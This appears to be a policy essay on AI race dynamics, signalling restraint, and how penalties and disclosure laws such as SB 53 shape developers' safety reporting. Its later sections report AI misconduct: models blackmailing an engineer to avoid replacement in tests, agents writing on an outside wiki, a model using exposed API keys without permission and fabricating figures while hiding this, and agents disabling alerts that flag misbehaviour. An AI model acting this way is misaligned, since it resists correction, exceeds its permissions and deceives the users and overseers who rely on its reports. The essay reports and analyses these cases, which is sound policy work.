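A hostile rising power also has a strong reason to feign peaceful intentions, because it can cooperate while its rivals are able to contain it, then exploit them once it is stronger. Its rivals may therefore learn little from its present behaviour about what it will do later. Its threats are more credible, however, because a state that expects to grow stronger will be more willing to carry them out.

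Finally, observers may not know which of a state's aims explains its behaviour. A hostile state can cooperate on matters it cares little about and present this as evidence that its wider intentions are friendly. When a state bargains over a threat, by contrast, it gains by revealing which issues matter most to it, because it wants concessions on those.

### Demonstrating US restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers an extreme case of a rising power, in which the United States is on course to develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. An adversary might attack beforehand to prevent this, so the United States would want to show that it would not use the AI that way. AI companies' secrecy matters too, because an adversary may regard their models as instruments of the state. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's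 abilities as an extension of American power.

The paper adapts the theory of costly signals to this problem and finds that accepting an up-front loss would not distinguish a restrained United States from an aggressive one. Suppose the United States would lose 4 in a war, whether it is restrained or aggressive, and would gain 10 from dominating its rivals if it is aggressive but nothing if it is restrained. To avoid war, a restrained United States would accept a loss of up to 4. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 14, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. Any up-front loss large enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore deter the restrained type too.

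A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise can work better. If the penalty is more than 10, even an aggressive United States would be better off keeping its promise. Both types would make the promise, so the adversary would learn nothing about American intentions, but it could still predict that the United States would keep its word.

Such a penalty is hard to create. Reputational damage might not deter a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The paper suggests that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, as a deposit that the host could seize or destroy if the United States broke its promise. But if powerful AI later made a country much richer, the largest deposit it could afford today might become trivial, and it might be able to take its chips back by force.

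Other proposals include giving Congress more control over the use of force, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. According to the paper, developers can't yet make models follow such documents reliably. An adversary would also have to verify that the United States had no hidden AI systems without those rules, which could require the kind of intrusive inspection that Coe and Vaynman show states resist. Leaders can also change, so a sincere promise by one government may not bind the next.

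An adversary need not be certain of American restraint, however. Suppose it considers American domination five times as bad as a preventive war. It should then hold back as long as it puts the chance of domination at 20% or less. If it were sure that the United States would gain the power to dominate, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of using that power was at most 20%. If the adversary instead saw an 80% chance that such power was possible, and an 80% chance that the United States would get it if so, a 31% chance of the United States using it would be low enough.

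This is the most persuasive part of the paper's case, since real governments have such doubts. But the doubts depend partly on secrecy about American AI. Openness would help if the United States proved that it was further from such power than its adversary feared. Proof that it was nearer would give the adversary more reason to attack, even if American intentions had not changed.

### Spies and moves outside the model

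In the race models, what each side knows is fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real states can disclose information or spy on each other, and they note that espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the American think tank IAPS, predicts that China will use its intelligence services to follow American AI closely.

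Espionage can reveal a rival's capability, which brings a race where each side knows only its own capability closer to one where both sides know both. Spies can also steal the techniques that give the leader its advantage. The forum post *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that spying shrinks the leader's lead and increases enmity. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, when both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If a theft cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 at an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 would give a 40% risk.

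These effects can be added to the models without changing how they work, but other missing moves are harder to add. In the models, a laggard can respond only by changing its safety level. A real laggard might sabotage the leader's data centres, seek an alliance, ask for an agreement or start a war. IAPS also suggests that a leader with a large enough advantage could interfere with its rivals' AI development. Leaving out an important move can make a model's predictions about the whole race wrong, and nobody can list every move in advance.

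This objection most weakens the conclusion that large, publicly known gaps are safe. That conclusion assumes that a developer too far behind to win will accept defeat, whereas *Demonstrating Restraint* examines the danger that it will attack instead. The finding that close rivals are tempted to cut corners holds up better, because it requires only that skimping on safety improves a developer's chance of winning. Even so, percentages such as 33% and 42% are useful for comparing assumptions within a model, and are not forecasts of how likely a disaster is.

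## How penalties and disclosure laws change what is reported

Outsiders' reactions to one safety report affect what developers put in the next one. If a developer publishes a bad test result and loses a contract to a rival that hid the same result, both have a reason to withhold bad results next time. What outsiders learn later therefore depends on whether they punish developers for bad results, for hiding them or for failing to test.

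### Punishing half the story

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, study companies that publish good environmental results and hide bad ones. In their model, a company has two activities, each with a good or bad result, and it may not know the results when it reports. It can withhold a result but can't fake one. An activist sometimes uncovers hidden results, but punishes the company only if it published a success while hiding a failure, not if it hid the failure and published nothing.

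Real activists sometimes behave like this. Lyon and Maxwell note that activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts against global warming, but gave less attention to Exxon, which had loudly doubted climate change.

The model also fits a developer that runs one test of whether its AI helps with biological weapons and another of whether it helps with cyberattacks. Suppose a good result is worth 1 to the developer's reputation and a bad one 0, and each test's result has a 50% chance of being available when the developer reports. Outsiders know that a strong developer gets good results 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. If a developer has one good result and one bad one but publishes only the good one, activists have a 50% chance of catching it, in which case it would lose 1.

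| Developer | Expected penalty for publishing only the good result | Value of publishing both | Value of publishing only the good one | Value of publishing neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Weak | 0 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.35 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Without the penalty, both developers publish only the good result. With the penalty, the weak developer publishes both results and the strong one publishes neither. Outsiders already expect the strong developer to do well, so it loses little by staying silent and would lose a lot by admitting a failure. They expect the weak developer to fail, so it gains a lot by proving a success and loses little by admitting a failure.

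In this example, the strong developer's silence slightly improves outsiders' estimates of its total, although Lyon and Maxwell describe that silence as a loss of information to the public. The average squared error of those estimates falls from 0.164 to 0.146, because the developer no longer reports a good result while hiding a bad one. But outsiders do lose detail, since a customer who wants to know about cyberattacks can't tell from silence which test went badly, or whether either did.

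A company is less likely to stay silent if outsiders expect it to know its own results. If the expected penalty were 1, a strong developer would publish both results if it had each one 90% of the time, but neither if it had each one half the time. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage companies to adopt systems for tracking their environmental impact.

Some evidence suggests that pressure increases disclosure. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports, although the amount of space is a poor measure of candour. The evidence that pressure discourages good companies from speaking is weaker. It includes interviews in which managers said they avoided promoting their good works for fear of looking self-serving.

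Punishing companies for hiding bad news can also lead them to disclose less good news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds this effect when companies risk being sued over undisclosed bad news. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have a serious incident and the law gets 27 of them to report it. Of the 73 developers that stay silent, 70 had no incident, so an observer can be 96% confident that a silent developer had none, compared with 72% if only three of the 30 had reported. A developer with a clean record then has little reason to pay for a report that proves it.

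### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

A developer that has to publish every result may run fewer tests. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

Suppose a test is free to run and has a 30% chance of a bad result. The developer gains 2 if it publishes a good result and loses 10 if it publishes a bad one. If it doesn't test, or hides the result, it gains and loses nothing. When the developer can hide bad results, testing is worth 70% of 2, or 1.4, on average. When it has to publish them, testing is worth 1.4 minus 30% of 10, or −1.6, so a developer that is allowed to skip the test will skip it.

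This example assumes that observers hold the same beliefs about a silent developer under both rules. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, let buyers draw their own conclusions and find that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is compulsory.

This can happen with the same numbers. When disclosure is voluntary, observers know that a developer could test and hide a bad result, so they treat silence as a bad result and the silent developer loses 10. It does better to test, because it then loses only 1.6 on average. When disclosure is compulsory and everyone obeys, a silent developer can't be hiding a result, so observers have no reason to think worse of it. It therefore avoids the test and loses nothing.

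Developers in this example are therefore better off under the compulsory rule, while observers are worse off. With no tests, observers know only that each model has a 70% chance of being good, so their average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0 under the voluntary rule. An industry that welcomes a disclosure law that doesn't require tests does not necessarily want to be open.

An enforced duty to test removes the problem, because the developer can no longer avoid a bad result by not testing. In the example, a developer saves 1.6 by skipping the test, so if inspectors catch one in five developers that skip it, the penalty has to be more than 8 to deter skipping.

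Regulators also have to choose the right test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Similarly, an AI company could pass a required test on the version of a model it sells without ever running the test on a more powerful version that its own staff use.

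Where a duty to test is impractical, Polinsky and Shavell find that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better. Suppose 60 of 100 developers test under a voluntary rule and hide their bad results. Observers who understand this have an average squared error of 0.145. A compulsory rule would raise the error to 0.168 if only 20 developers still tested, but lower it to 0.126 if 40 did. In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know.

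Real developers also test to find and fix problems. If the developer in the example could avoid a later loss of 6 by finding a bad result, testing would be worth 0.2 even with compulsory publication. Without that benefit, testing would be worth the same if outsiders punished a published bad result by 4 instead of 10. People who react harshly to candid reports may therefore discourage developers from testing.

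### The reaction to Claude's blackmail

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails saying that an engineer was having an affair and was about to replace it with another model. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of trials in which the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

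After Anthropic published a test in which Claude resorted to blackmail, headlines described an AI that blackmailed its engineers. A month later, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The first report therefore showed mainly that Anthropic had run the test and published the result, and was poor evidence that Claude was worse than its rivals.

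After the coverage, Anthropic published a second study that revealed more about blackmail than the first. One of its researchers, Sam Bowman, deleted a post about Claude reporting users' wrongdoing, saying that people were taking it out of context, but the finding stayed in the system card. Anthropic is only one company, though, and it has made candour about risk part of its reputation. Other companies may have seen the headlines and decided not to run such a test, and outsiders would not know.

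### OpenAI's incident reports

In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

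OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with reports on six other incidents. In one, a model searched for exposed API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the earnings figures a user wanted, it made them up, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user (Hürriyet Daily News).

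OpenAI said that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine. It also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc, partly because it had often waited until it had several incidents to report together. These reasons are plausible, but the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had more reason to publish once outsiders knew about the wiki. Jung and Kwon describe managers who similarly release mildly bad news after investors learn something worse.

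Whatever the motive, OpenAI's framework gives outsiders publication targets to check. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline. An incident can qualify even if it harmed nobody. Any employee can flag an incident, but senior safety staff decide what to investigate, and the company decides what to publish.

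Reporting speed matters because late reports have been common. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that one of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI reported it, and that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

OpenAI warned that the six reports don't show how often its models misbehave. The number of reports would be a poor guide to that anyway. Suppose two developers each have 30 incidents, but one searches more thoroughly, so it finds and publishes 24 of them while the other finds and publishes six. A reader who counts reports will wrongly conclude that the first developer's models are four times as bad. Readers could learn more if companies also published how many incidents staff had flagged and how much of the models' activity was monitored.

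### The FTC's demands

On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents on recent safety and security incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed them. The subpoenas also covered marketing materials. A day earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

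An investigation like this makes hiding a bad result riskier, but it doesn't necessarily make developers more open. Suppose the developer in the testing example thinks investigators have a 40% chance of finding a hidden bad result, and that it would lose 15 if they did. It now loses 0.4 on average if it tests and hides bad results, and still loses 1.6 if it tests and publishes them. It does best not to test at all, unless investigators also punish companies for not knowing.

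The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC's inquiry focuses heavily on whether the companies took reasonable precautions. A company that never tested its models would find that hard to show. The article also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested developers should be liable for harm if their cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks. That would give companies a reason to contain their tests better, but also to run fewer of them.

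No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI disclosed less after the blackmail headlines or the FTC's demands. OpenAI published another incident report on 20 October, six days after the subpoenas (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). This is weak evidence that the inquiry had no effect, because OpenAI had already promised such reports and may have been preparing this one beforehand. It is also too early to tell whether disclosure has fallen, and outsiders can't count the reports that a company decided not to write.

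### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require some disclosure from companies that fall under them or sign up to them. The table covers their rules for the largest developers or most capable models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
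| Testing | What the developer's own framework promises | What the developer's own framework promises | Evaluations of serious risks, usually with outside evaluators |
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same as SB 53 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
| Reported privately | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Critical incidents within 72 hours | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
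| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes developers say how they assess catastrophic risks and then do what they said. It doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a developer can reduce what it has to find out by promising less. The EU's AI Act comes closer to the duty to test that solves Matthews and Postlewaite's problem, because it requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks. The EU's code of practice sets out how they can comply. Companies don't have to sign it, and Meta refused, but the Act applies to them anyway.

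Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Claims too vague to disprove may not violate either law. EU regulators can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to their requests.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. Bad publicity from breaking the law may deter the largest companies more than the fine does.

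SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Other employees, such as an engineer on another team who notices a skipped test, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees there depend on the state's labour law. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and companies promise not to retaliate when they sign the code.

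These laws would still not cover many of the incidents that worried people in 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those on the wiki. For example, most of the events that SB 53 defines as critical incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer that finds its agents writing on someone else's website can therefore reasonably conclude that the law does not require it to report this.

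### What officials know and the public doesn't

Developers may be more candid in private. In the testing example, if a bad result goes only to a regulator and the developer loses 3 instead of 10, testing is worth 1.4 − 0.9, or 0.5, so the developer tests willingly. Private reports can also include details about weaknesses that would help an attacker if published. But people outside the government learn of the bad result only if officials publish it or visibly act on it.

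*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced SB 53, uses the examples of the tobacco industry and of oil companies whose own scientists accurately predicted global warming to argue that companies shouldn't control what the public knows about their risks. Besides disclosure by companies, the report recommends independent assessment, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. These don't depend on a company volunteering evidence against itself, but a regulator that receives the evidence privately still has to decide what to make public.

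The White House has chosen to tell the public little about its testing of AI models. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finalised the testing framework by the start of August. The framework is confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Semafor reports that officials briefed a handful of firms, and that others may not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

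Secrecy about which developers officials reviewed makes it harder to judge whether the developer of a released model was careful. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and officials review half of the careful ones and half of the careless ones. They persuade half of the careless developers they review to hold back their models. If the public knew which developers officials had reviewed, it could be 67% confident that a reviewed developer that released its model was careful, and 50% confident about an unreviewed one. Without that knowledge, it could be 57% confident about any developer that released a model.

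A company can say that it took part in a review. Sam Altman, for example, has said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public can't check what the reviewers tested, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.
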